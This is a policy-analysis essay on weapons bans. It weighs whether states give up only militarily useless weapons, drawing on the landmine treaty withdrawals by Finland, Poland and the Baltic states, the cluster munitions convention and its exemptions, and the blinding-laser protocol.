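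Mines and other unexploded weapons killed or injured at least 6,929 people in 2025, 10 per cent more than the year before and the most since 2020, according to MAG's *2026 Landmine Monitor out now* (2026). About 84 per cent of them were civilians. Associated Press' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026) reports 1,891 casualties in Myanmar, where both the army and its opponents lay mines widely, and 1,602 in Syria, where people are returning to contaminated land after the fall of the Assad government. Neither country is a party to the Mine Ban Treaty. These totals include casualties from other leftover explosives, so they overstate the harm from anti-personnel mines. For factory-made anti-personnel mines alone, ICBL-CMC counted 1,540 casualties in 2024, three times as many as in 2020.

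The United States has not joined the treaty, but for long periods it has followed some of its terms. It stopped exporting anti-personnel mines in 1992, and Bill Clinton said in 1998 that it would join by 2006 if the Pentagon found suitable alternatives. George W. Bush dropped that aim in 2004, though he also decided to give up mines that do not deactivate themselves. In 2014 Barack Obama ended production and ruled out use anywhere except the Korean Peninsula. Donald Trump lifted the geographical limit in 2020, and Joe Biden restored it in 2022. Between the Gulf War and Biden's decision, the United States is known to have used anti-personnel mines only once, when it used a single munition in Afghanistan in 2002.

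In November and December 2024, the Biden administration announced two transfers of anti-personnel mines to Ukraine, which ICBL-CMC describes as an apparent reversal of the 1992 export policy. A year later, the *Washington Post* reported that Pete Hegseth, the head of the Pentagon, had ordered an end to Biden's limits on their use.

The mines hardly changed over these three decades, so changes in the weapon cannot explain the swings in policy. Administrations differed in how much they valued the mines and the approval of allies. The exception for Korea lasted longer than most other parts of the policy. Obama and Biden were both willing to give up the mines everywhere else, but kept the right to use them in Korea, the one place where the United States had long prepared to help stop a large land invasion.

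### Russia's neighbours leave

At the start of 2025, eight parties to the treaty had a land border with Russia.

| State | Joined | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Norway | 1998 | Party |
| Belarus | 2003 | Party |
| Lithuania | 2003 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Estonia | 2004 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Latvia | 2005 | Left on 27 December 2025 |
| Ukraine | 2005 | Says it has suspended the treaty |
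| Finland | 2012 | Left on 10 January 2026 |
| Poland | 2012 | Left on 20 February 2026 |

Every state that has left the treaty borders Russia. Of the two neighbours that remain, Belarus is Russia's ally, and Norway has a short border in the far north and advanced weapons that its government considers good enough without mines. This pattern closely fits the idea that a state's willingness to give up mines depends on whom it expects to fight.

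It is less clear that the five withdrawals are separate pieces of evidence. Poland and the Baltic states announced their position together in March 2025, and Finland followed within weeks. Leaving as a group is politically easier than leaving alone, because critics have to spread their disapproval across several governments and none stands out as the only one to leave. ICBL-CMC notes that the public reaction of other parties was relatively muted. The fifth withdrawal could therefore have happened with a weaker military reason than the first may have needed.

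Ukraine could not leave in the same way. The treaty requires six months' notice, and if a state is in an armed conflict when the six months end, it remains bound until the conflict is over. In July 2025 Ukraine therefore notified the UN that it was suspending the treaty's operation. ICBL-CMC considers this unlawful, and Global Rift's *The Ottawa Treaty at 29* (2026) reports that Canada, the UN and legal experts also say the treaty does not allow suspension.

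Ukraine had never fully complied. It missed its 2010 deadline for destroying its stock, and ICBL-CMC sees growing signs that Ukraine has used mines, although the scale is unclear. Like Finland, Ukraine had joined the ban although Russia, its main enemy, had not. Its foreign ministry complains that mass use of mines has given Russia "an asymmetric advantage".

Ukraine's acceptance of American mines in late 2024 is better evidence about their utility than its legal argument, because Ukraine was losing ground at the time. Lloyd Austin, then the US defence secretary, said that Russia had begun to lead its attacks with soldiers on foot instead of armoured vehicles, and that the Ukrainians needed something to slow them down. Anti-vehicle mines, the main lawful substitute, do very little against soldiers on foot, so the change in Russian tactics had made them a worse substitute.

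### Finland's million mines

Finland's government had started to reconsider before the others announced their plans. In November 2024, its defence ministry told the news agency AFP that the armed forces had been reassessing mines since the summer because of lessons from Ukraine and the tense security situation. Parliament approved withdrawal by 157 votes to 18, according to Counter-IED Report's *Finland exits landmine ban treaty amid defence shift*, and the defence minister, Antti Häkkänen, called mines a defensive weapon especially suited to Finnish terrain. The Anti-Personnel Mine Ban Convention's *Finland* shows that the country gave notice on 10 July 2025 and left exactly six months later.

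In *From expendable to indispensable?* (2026), a study for FOI, Savolainen examines what made the ban possible for Finland and what changed. She cites political shifts in the United States and Finland, as well as Finnish demographic and economic conditions, but gives the most weight to new assessments of Russian strategy and tactics based on the war in Ukraine. In the model's terms, this is mainly a rise in *b*, what a state loses by giving up the weapon. Demography could also raise *b*, since a country with fewer young people to guard its border presumably gains more from a weapon that works unattended.

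This is in slight tension with Majamaa's account. If most Finns already thought mines were essential in 2012, they never saw them as expendable, and part of what changed must have been how likely they thought they were to need mines, or how much they valued the treaty. The two accounts are compatible if a weapon can seem essential in a war that hardly anyone expects. A government may then give up the weapon for the sake of other benefits, and take it back when war seems more likely.

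The Finnish forces now want to buy a million mines from domestic manufacturers for about €100 million, Mikkonen told the news agency STT in an interview that Demokraatti published. That is around €100 each, which is very little for a weapon that may last half a century in storage. One type is a tube-shaped mine with a tripwire, which soldiers fix above the ground, for instance to a tree. The other is a pressure mine, which they lay on the surface or bury. The plan would return the stock to its level before Finland joined the mine ban convention, according to 程 (2026), in *芬蘭擬佈百萬枚反人員地雷! 2030年代前恢復禁雷公約前庫存*, and all conscripts would learn to use the mines.

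Some training began at once. *In Finland's forests, soldiers re-learn how to lay anti-personnel mines* (Rabechault, 2026) describes a conscript stringing a blue tripwire between two pines less than a month after the withdrawal took effect. The weapons will take longer. Mikkonen hopes production will start in 2028, and as of October 2026 the forces were still sounding out manufacturers. 程 expects the first deliveries in 2027 and the last in the 2030s, while Savolainen thinks full operational capability is possible by the end of 2027. Her date probably depends on the converted directional mines, since the new factories would hardly have started production by then.

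The treaty causes part of the delay. Mikkonen says that Finland has to buy its mines at home partly because most of its partner countries are still parties to the treaty and cannot make them. Of the countries with which Finland has traded arms, he mentions only the United States, South Korea and Israel as never having joined. The treaty can therefore delay a state from getting mines even after it leaves, if enough suppliers remain parties.

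Using mines could also make it harder for allies to help defend Finland. Sweden leads NATO's planned land force there, but Nordic Defence Sector reports that, under Sweden's strict reading of the treaty, its troops may not transport mines, help plan operations that will use them, or operate in sectors where Finns have laid them. Swedish soldiers who did so could face prosecution. Finland and its allies may yet find a way round these restrictions.

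Mikkonen says that nobody will lay live mines in peacetime, and that after a war the army will know where its mines are and clear them. He also recalls that mines caused accidents in Lapland after the Second World War, which gives Finland reason to be careful. Blagden's study gives reason to doubt the second promise, because the armies he examined usually meant to keep good maps too. Mark Hiznay, the Landmine Monitor's ban policy editor, warned in a press release (Landmine Monitor, 2025) that clearing mined land can take decades and enormous resources.

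### Low utility or low threat?

Finland and the others may have drawn the wrong lesson from Ukraine. Minefields certainly held up the Ukrainian counteroffensive of 2023. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of RUSI, a British defence institute, reported that Russian engineers had increased the depth of some minefields from about 120 metres to as much as 500. But anti-vehicle mines, which remain legal, caused much of the delay, together with artillery, helicopters and drones. It is very hard to say how much shorter the delay would have been without the anti-personnel mines.

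Drones also make the comparison harder. Anti-personnel mines are more valuable if Russia attacks with small groups of infantry, because anti-vehicle mines stop fewer of the attackers. But they are less valuable now that cheap drones can find and kill people on foot far more easily than anything an army had in 1997. Mikkonen says that information from Ukrainians about types of mine and their effects was one reason Finland left the treaty. That information deserves some weight, since few people know more about the subject, but it is not independent evidence, because Ukraine wanted to be free to use mines itself.

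The number of states that stayed is also weaker evidence than it looks. The treaty has 162 parties, and two of the newest, Tonga and the Marshall Islands, are Pacific island states that are unlikely to face a ground invasion. Their membership shows that the ban is popular, but not that it can hold when states have a strong military reason to use mines. Lebanon's accession during an invasion is much better evidence, because its government valued the treaty more than the option of using mines against a real threat.

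The landmine ban supports the weak version of the claim. States that expected to need mines joined less often, and the states that left were those that had come to expect it. The ban does not support the idea that mines were useless and therefore easy to ban. Watts counted them as effective, the Pentagon considered them effective in Korea, and Finland joined while many Finns thought the same. Most parties had little use for mines because they faced little threat, and a treaty cannot keep a threat low when the state that poses it has not signed.

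Finland comes close to refuting the strong version. It agreed to give up a weapon that it rated highly and could not fully replace, and it remained a party to the treaty for almost 14 years. But it withdrew before any war had tested its restraint, so its case meets every measure of success except the most demanding one. A defender of the strong version could fairly say that the claim predicts this outcome.

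Because Russia is outside the treaty, the withdrawals don't show whether rivals can give up a useful weapon together. Greece and Türkiye are a closer test of that, since they share a land border, have come near to war more than once, and are both still parties.

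## Cluster munitions and blinding lasers: bans that left substitutes legal

Under the landmine ban, Finland kept its directional mines and gave up only the tripwires that let them work unattended. The treaties on cluster munitions and blinding lasers draw similar lines more deliberately. Each bans a weapon that works but lets armed forces use something close to it. Because the people who draft a treaty help decide which alternatives stay legal, they can make even a useful weapon easier to give up.

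### What cluster munitions do, and why duds kill civilians

Riordan, in *Convention on Cluster Munitions*, gives the example of an enemy airstrip, where one large bomb leaves one crater that a repair crew can quickly fill, while a cluster munition may leave hundreds and close the runway for days. Cluster munitions also work well against infantry and vehicles spread over a wide area, and against targets whose position an army knows only roughly, such as guns that have just fired and are about to move. According to *A Guide to Cluster Munitions* (2009), from the Geneva demining centre GICHD, the attacker needs fewer strikes, so it exposes fewer crews to return fire and has less ammunition to haul. A salvo of 12 American M26 rockets scatters 7,728 submunitions (the small explosives inside), each able to pierce armour and throw out fragments.

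Most submunitions have a simple mechanical fuze that needs a hard knock at the right angle. Soft ground, long storage and collisions in the air can stop it from working. In southern Lebanon, banana plants and olive groves slowed the submunitions' fall, so the striker sometimes came to rest against the detonator without setting it off. A slight movement could explode the dud years later. Those 12 rockets leave about 77 duds if 1 per cent of their submunitions fail, and about 770 if 10 per cent fail.

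Manufacturers base their failure rates on tests, but GICHD finds considerable evidence that rates in war are often much higher. For the Falklands war of 1982, the campaign group Landmine Action compared the number of duds that British teams had cleared with the number of submunitions dropped, and estimated that at least 9.6 per cent had failed. The true rate may be higher because the teams may have missed some duds. The 30 per cent rate used by the clearance programme in Laos is a planning assumption, not a measurement.

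The most important evidence came from Lebanon in 2006, when Israel fired the M85, a newer submunition designed to destroy itself if it did not explode on landing. It failed less often than the older types Israel used alongside it, but more often than its makers had claimed. A 2007 study of the strike sites by Colin King, Ove Dullum and Grethe Østern found a failure rate of about 10 per cent. States that wanted to keep cluster munitions had argued for a reliability rule, such as allowing only those with a failure rate below 1 per cent, and the M85 had seemed to be the kind of weapon such a rule would permit.

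### How useful they were in Iraq, Kosovo and Lebanon

There is less good evidence about what the weapon achieved. GICHD writes that cluster strikes devastated and demoralised Iraqi units in 1991, and that people largely credited them with the shortness of the four-day ground war. That probably gives one weapon too much credit, since the air campaign had lasted more than five weeks and used many kinds of bomb. *Munitions Employing Sensor-fuzed Submunitions* (Jenzen-Jones, 2021) also cites an official American count of at least 25 US military personnel killed by unexploded submunitions in that war.

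In Kosovo in 1999, allied aircraft dropped more than 240,000 submunitions. According to GICHD, these submunitions killed or injured at least 75 civilians at the time and more than 150 people afterwards, and clearing the duds cost about $30 million. In Iraq in 2003, American and British forces dropped fewer cluster bombs on populated areas than in earlier wars, but their rockets and artillery shells still caused significant casualties. Israel may have fired two million submunitions or more into southern Lebanon in 2006. Landmine Action found that 60 per cent of the strikes were centred within 500 metres of the middle of a residential area.

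According to Just Security's *To Ban New Weapons or Regulate Their Use?*, the Pentagon argues that cluster munitions have clear military utility, reduce the risk to American troops, and may harm fewer civilians than one large bomb would, for example if an enemy has put a weapon on the roof of an occupied building. The last point is reasonable for a strike that lands where it should and leaves few duds, but many of the strikes in Lebanon did neither.

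### The treaty's definition

After Lebanon, failure rates were hard to trust, and the negotiators defined the permitted weapons by how they are built. The treaty text, in the UK government's *Convention on Cluster Munitions* (2010), broadly defines a cluster munition as any conventional munition designed to release explosive submunitions that each weigh less than 20 kilograms. The definition excludes munitions that release smoke, flares or chaff, those with electrical or electronic effects, and those made only for air defence. The treaty does not cover mines either.

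A weapon that fits the broad definition is still lawful if it meets all five of these conditions:

1. It contains fewer than ten explosive submunitions, which limits both the area it can cover and the number of duds it can leave.
2. Each submunition weighs more than four kilograms. Ordinary ones often weigh a few hundred grams, so this rules out nearly all of them.
3. Each submunition is designed to detect and engage a single target object, so the weapon cannot simply saturate an area.
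4. Each has an electronic self-destruction mechanism, which blows it up if the main fuze has not.
5. Each has an electronic self-deactivating feature, such as a battery that runs down for good, so that a dud loses the power it needs to fire.

The word "electronic" is important because a factory can test every electronic circuit, whereas it can test only a sample of its mechanical fuzes.

The weapons that meet the conditions are mainly anti-tank artillery shells. EDR Magazine's *SMArt is back!* explains that the ban covers the common dual-purpose shells, which scatter dozens of small submunitions, but not the German SMArt 155 shell. SMArt 155 and the Franco-Swedish BONUS shell each release two submunitions, which spin as they slowly descend so that their sensors sweep the ground in a narrowing spiral. When a BONUS submunition's laser scanner and infrared sensor both match a target's profile,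 it fires a slug of metal through the thin armour on the vehicle's roof.

| Weapon | Submunitions | Each seeks its own target | Status under the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SMArt 155 shell (Germany) | 2 | Yes | Legal |
| BONUS shell (France and Sweden) | 2 | Yes | Legal |
| CBU-105 bomb (United States) | 40 | Yes | Banned |
| Ogre shell (France) | 63 | No | Banned |
| M26 rocket (United States) | 644 | No | Banned |

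The treaty covers more than obsolete weapons. It also bans the CBU-105, which carries far more submunitions than the treaty allows. Jenzen-Jones reports that an American air controller called in 16 of them near Kirkuk in April 2003, against Iraqi vehicles, guns and troops along a four-kilometre ridge. The controller said they destroyed more in five minutes than 16 ordinary bombs, guided or unguided, could have. His remarks come from a publication by Textron, the manufacturer, so they may not be typical, but the weapon was clearly useful.

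### What the possessors gave up

France agreed to scrap the Ogre, though it was a fairly modern cluster shell. One shell covered between 10,000 and 18,000 square metres, and each of its 244-gram submunitions could self-destruct, according to Borrie (2009) in *Unacceptable Harm*. By June 2016 France had destroyed 34,876 cluster munitions containing 14.9 million submunitions (Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor, *Cluster Munition Ban Policy*). But France had last used cluster munitions in 1991 and had stopped making them in 2002, according to the French foreign ministry's *Eliminating cluster munitions*.

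Britain is a better test, because it gave up a weapon that its armed forces still wanted. They had fired M85 submunitions around Basra in 2003, in Britain's last major war, and the defence ministry wanted an exemption for the M85 until Gordon Brown, the prime minister, gave way during the final negotiations in Dublin in 2008.

Both countries had lawful substitutes, including a guided rocket with a single warhead that their M26 launchers could also fire. The United States, although outside the treaty, later developed a version of this rocket that sprays about 180,000 tungsten fragments over an area and leaves no submunitions behind. The substitutes only partly replace cluster munitions, because SMArt and BONUS are made for armoured vehicles and are of little use against scattered infantry, and a guided rocket needs fairly exact coordinates. Possessors therefore lost some capability, but much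 less than they would have under a treaty that banned every weapon with submunitions.

The exemption also puts civilians at risk. Jenzen-Jones notes that older target-seeking submunitions have only a limited ability to distinguish military vehicles from civilian ones.

### Fighting beside allies that still use them

Many states that wanted the ban rely on American air power, and the United States was not going to join. Article 21 therefore lets a party take part in military operations with states that might use cluster munitions. The party itself must not use, acquire, stockpile or transfer the weapons, or expressly request their use when it alone chooses the munitions. It must also tell its allies about its obligations and try to discourage them from using the weapons. Riordan defends the clause by arguing that troops who need help can seldom dictate which weapons an ally will use to save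 them. Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor notes that Germany pressed hard for such a clause.

In the model's terms, the clause lowers *b*, what a state loses by giving up the weapon, because its allies can still use the weapon in the same war. But the clause also weakens the ban, since a party can benefit from cluster strikes as long as it does not order them. The Mine Ban Treaty has no such clause, which helps to explain why Swedish forces may find it hard to work alongside Finnish ones.

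### Ukraine and the American transfers

Russia and Ukraine have both used cluster munitions in their current war. American law has restricted their export since 2009. According to Human Rights Watch's *Türkiye seeks to transfer US cluster munitions to Ukraine* (2026), President Biden bypassed the restriction to make at least seven transfers to Ukraine between July 2023 and October 2024. Euromaidan Press' *Türkiye wants to send Ukraine old US-made cluster munitions* adds that Ukraine promised in writing not to fire the American shells in urban areas where civilians live.

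When the United States first transferred cluster munitions to Ukraine, Biden said that Ukraine was running out of ammunition and that the United States was running low too. He was referring to ordinary artillery shells, the most obvious substitute for cluster shells. A substitute that is adequate in a short war can run out in a long one. A state that assesses the utility of cluster munitions in peacetime, when its depots are full, may therefore underestimate it.

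The Turkish deal shows that armies can value the same shell very differently. Türkiye wants to sell Ukraine 47,000 artillery projectiles, 2,524 M26 rockets and 70 ballistic missiles, which together hold over 10 million submunitions. The United States retired the projectiles in 1994, and Türkiye wants to clear out old stock to pay for newer equipment. Ukraine wants the weapons to strengthen its artillery. The US Congress did not formally object in the time allowed, and negotiations were continuing when IntelliNews published *Ankara ‘incompetence’ exposes sensitive US arms sale to Ukraine*. The Pentagon said that at most 2.35 per cent of the submunitions in the first American shells would fail. At that rate the Turkish stock would leave about 240,000 duds, and at 10 per cent about a million.

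Cluster munitions killed or injured at least 1,063 people worldwide in 2025, the third-highest annual toll on record according to *Cluster bomb casualties near record, driven by Ukraine* (Le Poidevin, 2026). *Wichtigste Erkenntnisse Streubomben-Monitor 2026* (Handicap International, 2026) counts 927 of these casualties in Ukraine and finds that, worldwide, attacks caused 946 and duds 117. More reliable fuzes would therefore have prevented few of the 2025 casualties, though duds from that year's attacks may kill people for decades.

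### Lithuania leaves

Lithuania had never made, stockpiled, transferred or used cluster munitions. In its notice of withdrawal, reproduced in the United Nations' *Lithuania* (2024), it says that it signed the ban in 2008 hoping that others in the region would follow, and that this hope had failed. Russia had not joined, had invaded Ukraine and was using the weapon widely there. The withdrawal took effect on 6 March 2025, nine months before the first withdrawals from the landmine ban.

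The Lithuanian Ministry of National Defence argued that cluster munitions are highly effective for defending large areas, and that using them in place of standard ammunition cuts cost and logistical burden by nearly half because an army needs far fewer rounds. Like the landmine treaty, the cluster munitions treaty forbids withdrawal during a war, so the ministry wanted to leave while it still had time to buy the weapons and train with them. It described the ban as a commitment that states typically make when their neighbours do not threaten them. Here a government explaining its own decision makes an argument very close to the weak version of the claim about utility.

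The ministry also complained that the treaty restricted allied forces on Lithuanian soil, although Article 21 is meant to allow cooperation with such allies. The clause works well for a state that sends troops to a coalition abroad, but it gives much less guidance for a state that expects to fight at home and wants its allies to store and fire cluster munitions there.

Lithuania told the UN that it would buy advanced cluster munitions with self-destruct features, which reduce the danger to civilians. The treaty already allowed it to buy weapons such as SMArt 155, so it must have wanted something the exemption did not cover, presumably the ability to hit infantry and other targets spread over a wide area. The M85's record in Lebanon is a reason to be cautious about the promise of self-destruct features.

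### How states came to ban blinding lasers

By the early 1990s, armies used lasers to measure distances and guide bombs, and some were working on lasers to attack enemy sights or eyes. During the Falklands war, British warships carried a laser meant to dazzle pilots. The US Army sent a vehicle-mounted laser called Stingray to the Gulf in 1991 but did not use it, and later developed the Laser Countermeasure System, which a soldier could mount on a rifle. This system was officially meant to find and disable optical equipment, but it could also blind the person looking through it. In 1995 the Chinese manufacturer Norinco was offering the ZM-87, a portable laser that could injure eyes at a distance of two kilometres or more.

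Sweden and the ICRC led the effort to ban blinding lasers. Between 1989 and 1991 the ICRC held four meetings of military, legal and medical experts, which Human Rights Watch's *Precedent for Preemption* describes. The experts warned that the lasers would be light and easy to carry, and that terrorists and repressive governments would get hold of them. The ICRC later estimated that one would cost no more than an ordinary rifle. The 1991 meeting concluded that rich countries would have the weapon to themselves for 20 or 30 years at most. Human Rights Watch says this reasoning helped persuade armed forces that they would be better off if nobody had blinding lasers than if everybody did. This is an argument for reciprocal restraint because it rests on *g*, what a state gains when its rivals also give up the weapon.

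The United States at first opposed a ban because it considered blinding lasers lawful and feared that a ban would endanger its other military lasers. On 1 September 1995, a few weeks before the CCW review conference in Vienna, the defence secretary, William Perry, announced that the United States would not use lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness and would support a treaty against them. Members of Congress, veterans' groups and Human Rights Watch had been pressing for the change. The prospect of cheap copies probably also mattered, because they could have blinded American pilots and gunners. The proposed text helped too, by protecting the lasers the Pentagon cared about most. All these reasons favoured the change, so this case alone cannot show how much each contributed.

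The conference adopted the protocol in October 1995, and the US Army cancelled its rifle-mounted laser in the same month.

### What stayed legal

The protocol bans lasers "specifically designed" to blind permanently, even if blinding is only one of their combat functions. It defines permanent blindness as an irreversible, uncorrectable and seriously disabling loss of sight, equivalent to vision worse than 20/200 measured using both eyes.

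The ban on blinding lasers covers only "unenhanced vision", meaning the naked eye or an eye with glasses or contact lenses. It does not cover a laser designed to damage a tank's sight, even if the laser blinds the gunner looking through the sight. Nor does it cover blinding as a side effect of lawful laser use, such as measuring the distance to a target, though parties must take feasible precautions to avoid this. Dazzlers remain lawful because their effect is temporary, and lasers powerful enough to burn a target are lawful too. States may also continue research on the banned weapon.

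These exceptions left armed forces with almost everything they wanted from lasers, including the dazzlers that Crootof considers a close substitute.

### The dispute over the precedent

Human Rights Watch presents the protocol as a model for a pre-emptive ban on autonomous weapons. It argues that states acted before any army had used the weapon, that a specific rule settled doubts about whether general law already forbade it, and that the ban did not hold back useful laser technology. It also suggests that stigma helped keep blinding lasers from ever being produced or used, even by states outside the protocol. The production claim is probably too strong, since Norinco already had a blinding laser for sale, but blinding lasers have not become a common weapon.

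Sceptics reply that armies gave up little under the ban, because it took away one minor weapon and they already had rifles, artillery and dazzlers. They are right, so the protocol is no evidence that states will give up a weapon they need. But it is reasonable evidence that states can ban one use of a technology and allow others when the line is clear, and that a ban is easier to agree on before armies have bought the weapon and trained with it.

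Charles Dunlap, a retired US Air Force general and lawyer, objects to the ban on blinding lasers in Just Security. The law forbids a laser that blinds a soldier but permits one that burns him to death, which seems backwards to Dunlap because being blind is better than being dead. He adds that a ban reflects the science of its time and may stay unchanged even after medicine learns to restore sight. He would rather judge weapons by their effects under the general laws of war.

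He is right that the rule looks strange if a soldier must choose between blinding an enemy and killing him. But armies would probably have used blinding lasers alongside lethal weapons, so blindings could have risen by more than deaths fell. A blinded soldier is also easier to kill. Soldiers who want to stop somebody without killing him can often use a dazzler. The point about frozen science applies better to some bans than to others. The five conditions in the cluster munition treaty made room for better technology, and the laser protocol would presumably not cover a laser whose effects doctors could reverse.

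### The two bans on the four measures of success

| Measure | Cluster munitions | Blinding lasers |
|---|---|---|
| Adoption | 2008, by willing states outside the CCW | 1995, by consensus within the CCW |
| Possessors joining | France, Germany and Britain joined; the United States, Russia and China did not | The United States, Russia and China all joined |
| Change in behaviour | Parties destroyed their stocks; several non-parties still use the weapon | The United States cancelled a programme; no army is known to use the weapon widely |
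| Lasting through a crisis | One party left when the threat grew | No clear test |

More of the major military powers have joined the laser protocol than the cluster munitions convention, but joining it required much less of them. None had to destroy a large stockpile or give up a weapon that its war plans relied on.

Cluster munitions offer more evidence of changed behaviour, because parties destroyed weapons that some of them had recently used. The stigma is weaker among states outside the treaty. In December 2025, 138 states, including 25 non-parties, voted for a UN resolution supporting the convention, Handicap International reports. Only Russia and the United States voted against it, the United States for the first time. Three months earlier, Israel had signed a three-year contract to make cluster munitions for the United States.

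Neither ban has been tested in a war that gave a party strong reason to use the banned weapon. No former possessor that destroyed its cluster munitions has since had to fight off a large invasion. Russia and Ukraine are both parties to the laser protocol, and there has been no confirmed use of blinding lasers in the war between them. But an army with plenty of cheap explosive drones has little reason to want a weapon that only blinds, so this may not be evidence of restraint.

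A defender of the strong version can argue that both treaties fit the claim because legal substitutes lowered the military utility of the banned weapons. But negotiators can then partly create low utility through their choice of what to leave legal. The claim would rule out a ban only where they cannot separate a weapon's harmful uses from those that states insist on keeping.

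## Whether low utility produces bans or campaigns produce the belief in it

Negotiators can make a weapon easier to give up by leaving a close substitute legal. Campaigners may have a similar effect before negotiations start, by persuading governments that the weapon was never worth much. If they can, the argument that low utility makes bans possible partly reverses cause and effect, because the campaign against a weapon would have produced its reputation as obsolete.

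### The case that campaigns change what a weapon seems worth

Realists explain state behavior mainly by power and threats, and they tend to assume that armies know how useful their weapons are. Constructivists think a state's view of its interests depends partly on ideas, which other people can change. In *Reversing the Gun Sights*, Price (1998) tested the constructivist view on landmines, which looked like a hard case for it because scholars had mostly found private campaigners influencing policy on subjects other than security.

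Price argues that the campaigners taught governments what their interests were, partly by shifting the burden of proof. Armies had laid mines for decades without having to explain why, but the campaigners demanded that any government that wanted to keep its mines show publicly that it needed them. The burden of proof matters most when evidence is thin. Nobody had good measurements of how much longer a minefield delays an attack than lawful obstacles do, so whichever side had to prove its case was likely to lose.

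In *Weapons prohibitions through immanent critique*, Petrova (2018) rejects the realist view that only militarily useless weapons get banned. The paper covers landmines and cluster munitions. "Immanent critique" means judging people by principles they already accept, and campaigners asked whether these weapons met the rules of war that armies already claimed to follow. Petrova addressed utility most directly in an earlier working paper, *Banning Obsolete Weapons or Reshaping Perceptions of Military Utility* (2010), which argues that defining a weapon as effective or ineffective is part of the struggle to prohibit it. On this view, people who say that states gave up mines because mines were obsolete are repeating a judgement that the campaign helped to establish.

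The working paper also disputes a second realist explanation, that states can ban cheap weapons that help the weak against the strong. This explanation fits blinding lasers fairly well, since fear of cheap copies helped persuade armed forces to support a ban. But it fits landmines badly, because the strongest military powers kept theirs while many weaker states gave them up.

A campaign can bring a state into a treaty in two ways that are easy to confuse. It may convince the government that the weapon adds little, which lowers *b* in the model (what the state loses by renouncing the weapon). Or it may leave the weapon's perceived utility unchanged but make the weapon embarrassing to keep, which raises *h* (the gain from joining whatever others do).

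### What campaigners did and how officials responded

The landmine campaigners began by collecting evidence of harm. Erickson recounts that in the 1970s the major powers blamed the problem on irresponsible use by guerrillas and less developed armies, and nobody had the data to refute them. Better evidence came in the 1980s from Afghanistan and from areas where the United States had fought the Vietnam war. In 1991 Asia Watch and Physicians for Human Rights estimated that one Cambodian in 236 had lost a limb, mostly to mines. Three years later President Clinton told the UN General Assembly that the world had 85 million anti-personnel mines, a rough figure that was probably too high, and proposed eliminating them eventually. His proposal assumed that armies would find alternatives first, so he had accepted the campaigners' account of the harm but not the claim that armies could already do without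 mines.

In the British debate on cluster munitions, campaigners demanded proof that the weapons were useful. In April 2003 the defence secretary, Geoff Hoon, defended them in Parliament as protection for British troops. The campaign group Landmine Action pressed the ministry for the studies behind its position, and concluded in 2005 that the government had never properly assessed the harm to civilians. In March 2007 Des Browne, by then the defence secretary, immediately withdrew Britain's older cluster bombs and rockets but kept the M85, which the ministry said it still needed. The treaty negotiations then shifted the burden of proof further onto governments, because the draft text banned everything with explosive submunitions and left a space for exclusions that governments had to argue for.

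Retired officers were useful because ministers could not easily dismiss them as ignorant of war. In 1994 Clinton had spoken only of eventually eliminating mines. On 16 May 1996, six weeks after the open letter from Schwarzkopf and fourteen others, he announced that the United States would actively seek a worldwide ban. He also gave up mines that do not destroy themselves, except in Korea and for training. The letter may have contributed to his decision, though he was already under pressure from Congress. The letter did not change the official military view, which the Joint Chiefs repeated to Congress the following year.

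Campaigners asked not only whether a weapon worked but also whether its benefits justified its harm. In November 2006 American diplomats opposed negotiating a new agreement on cluster munitions, arguing that armies needed only to apply the existing rules properly. By 2008 the Pentagon had accepted harm to civilians as a reason to limit the weapon. Robert Gates, the defence secretary, ordered that after 2018 American forces use only cluster munitions with a dud rate of 1 per cent or less. But his policy still described the weapons as having clear military utility, and in 2017, with replacements not ready, the Pentagon dropped the deadline. Manufacturers had noticed the argument too. Petrova cites American newspaper reports from April 2003 about a "civilian friendly" cluster bomb and its maker Textron's efforts to reduce civilian deaths.

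Finally, campaigners made it embarrassing to have the weapon. A post on Duck of Minerva, a blog about international politics, calls this "a form of persuasive humiliation" and says it was an explicit strategy of Landmine Action. When Diana, Princess of Wales, visited Angolan minefields in January 1997 and called for a ban, a junior defence minister in Britain's Conservative government described her as a loose cannon. The government said it eventually wanted a worldwide ban but needed mines until then. In May the new Labour foreign secretary, Robin Cook, announced that Britain would give up its mines without waiting for other countries. Labour had campaigned on the issue, so the election explains at least part of the change, although public feeling about mines gave the party a reason to take up the issue.

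In most of these cases, political leaders changed their position while the armed forces kept their opinion of the weapon. The clearest exception is Browne's withdrawal of the older cluster bombs, and even there the ministry may have given up old stock to keep the M85. In *Entrapping Gulliver*, Adam Bower describes a similar pattern in the American decision in 2014 to adopt most of the landmine ban. He attributes the decision to "rhetorical entrapment", in which critics exploit the gap between what officials say and what they do. Critics could, for example, hold Clinton's conditional promise to join by 2006 against his successors. Bower stresses that the 2014 decision came despite longstanding military opposition, so the decision is better evidence that the campaign raised *h* than that it lowered *b*.

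### Judging utility after the result is known

If people infer a weapon's utility from whether states banned it, no case can disprove the claim that states ban only weapons of low utility. Even a state's withdrawal from a ban would be taken to show that the weapon had become valuable again. Constructivists can make the same mistake. No military opinion could count against their view if they assume that the campaign persuaded every officer who doubts a weapon and has not yet persuaded those who defend it.

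A fair test needs evidence of a weapon's utility from before the campaign against it. Once a campaign begins, armed forces have a reason to exaggerate the weapon's value and campaigners have a reason to play it down. For example, Wilson Quarterly's *Defending Land Mines* reports that in 2000 John Troxell of the US Army War College argued that landmines were still valuable, citing the need to defend South Korea. He may well have been right, but he was writing while Clinton's promise to join the treaty was still pending.

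The earlier evidence could include doctrine, stockpiles, purchases and official assessments, which vary in quality. A stockpile may survive because nobody has paid to destroy it, and a manual may repeat an older one. Recent purchases are stronger evidence, because the army could have spent the money on something else. The best evidence would be a confidential assessment comparing the weapon with its alternatives, written before anyone proposed a ban.

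For landmines, a sensible cut-off is 1992, when the main campaign coalition formed. The American record from the Gulf War of 1991, just before that date, is ambiguous. The army took far more mines to the region than it used, so what the case shows depends largely on whether utility is measured by planning or by use.

The equivalent coalition against cluster munitions formed in November 2003. By then France had largely given up the weapon, whereas Britain had relied on it in Iraq that spring. The date is an imperfect cut-off, because people had criticised cluster bombs since the Vietnam war and this may have influenced France. Even so, it shows a difference between the two states that a list of the treaty's parties would not.

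### Why a long list of parties can mislead

States that need a weapon least have the least reason to hesitate over banning it, so they tend to join first. Counting members can therefore overstate how much military value states have given up. Suppose 150 states would incur losses spread evenly between 0 and 15 from giving up a weapon, and each would gain a benefit of 5 from joining the ban. The 50 states that would lose less than 5 join. They make up a third of all states, but they lose an average of only 2.5 each, compared with 7.5 across all 150, so they give up only a ninth of the weapon's total value.

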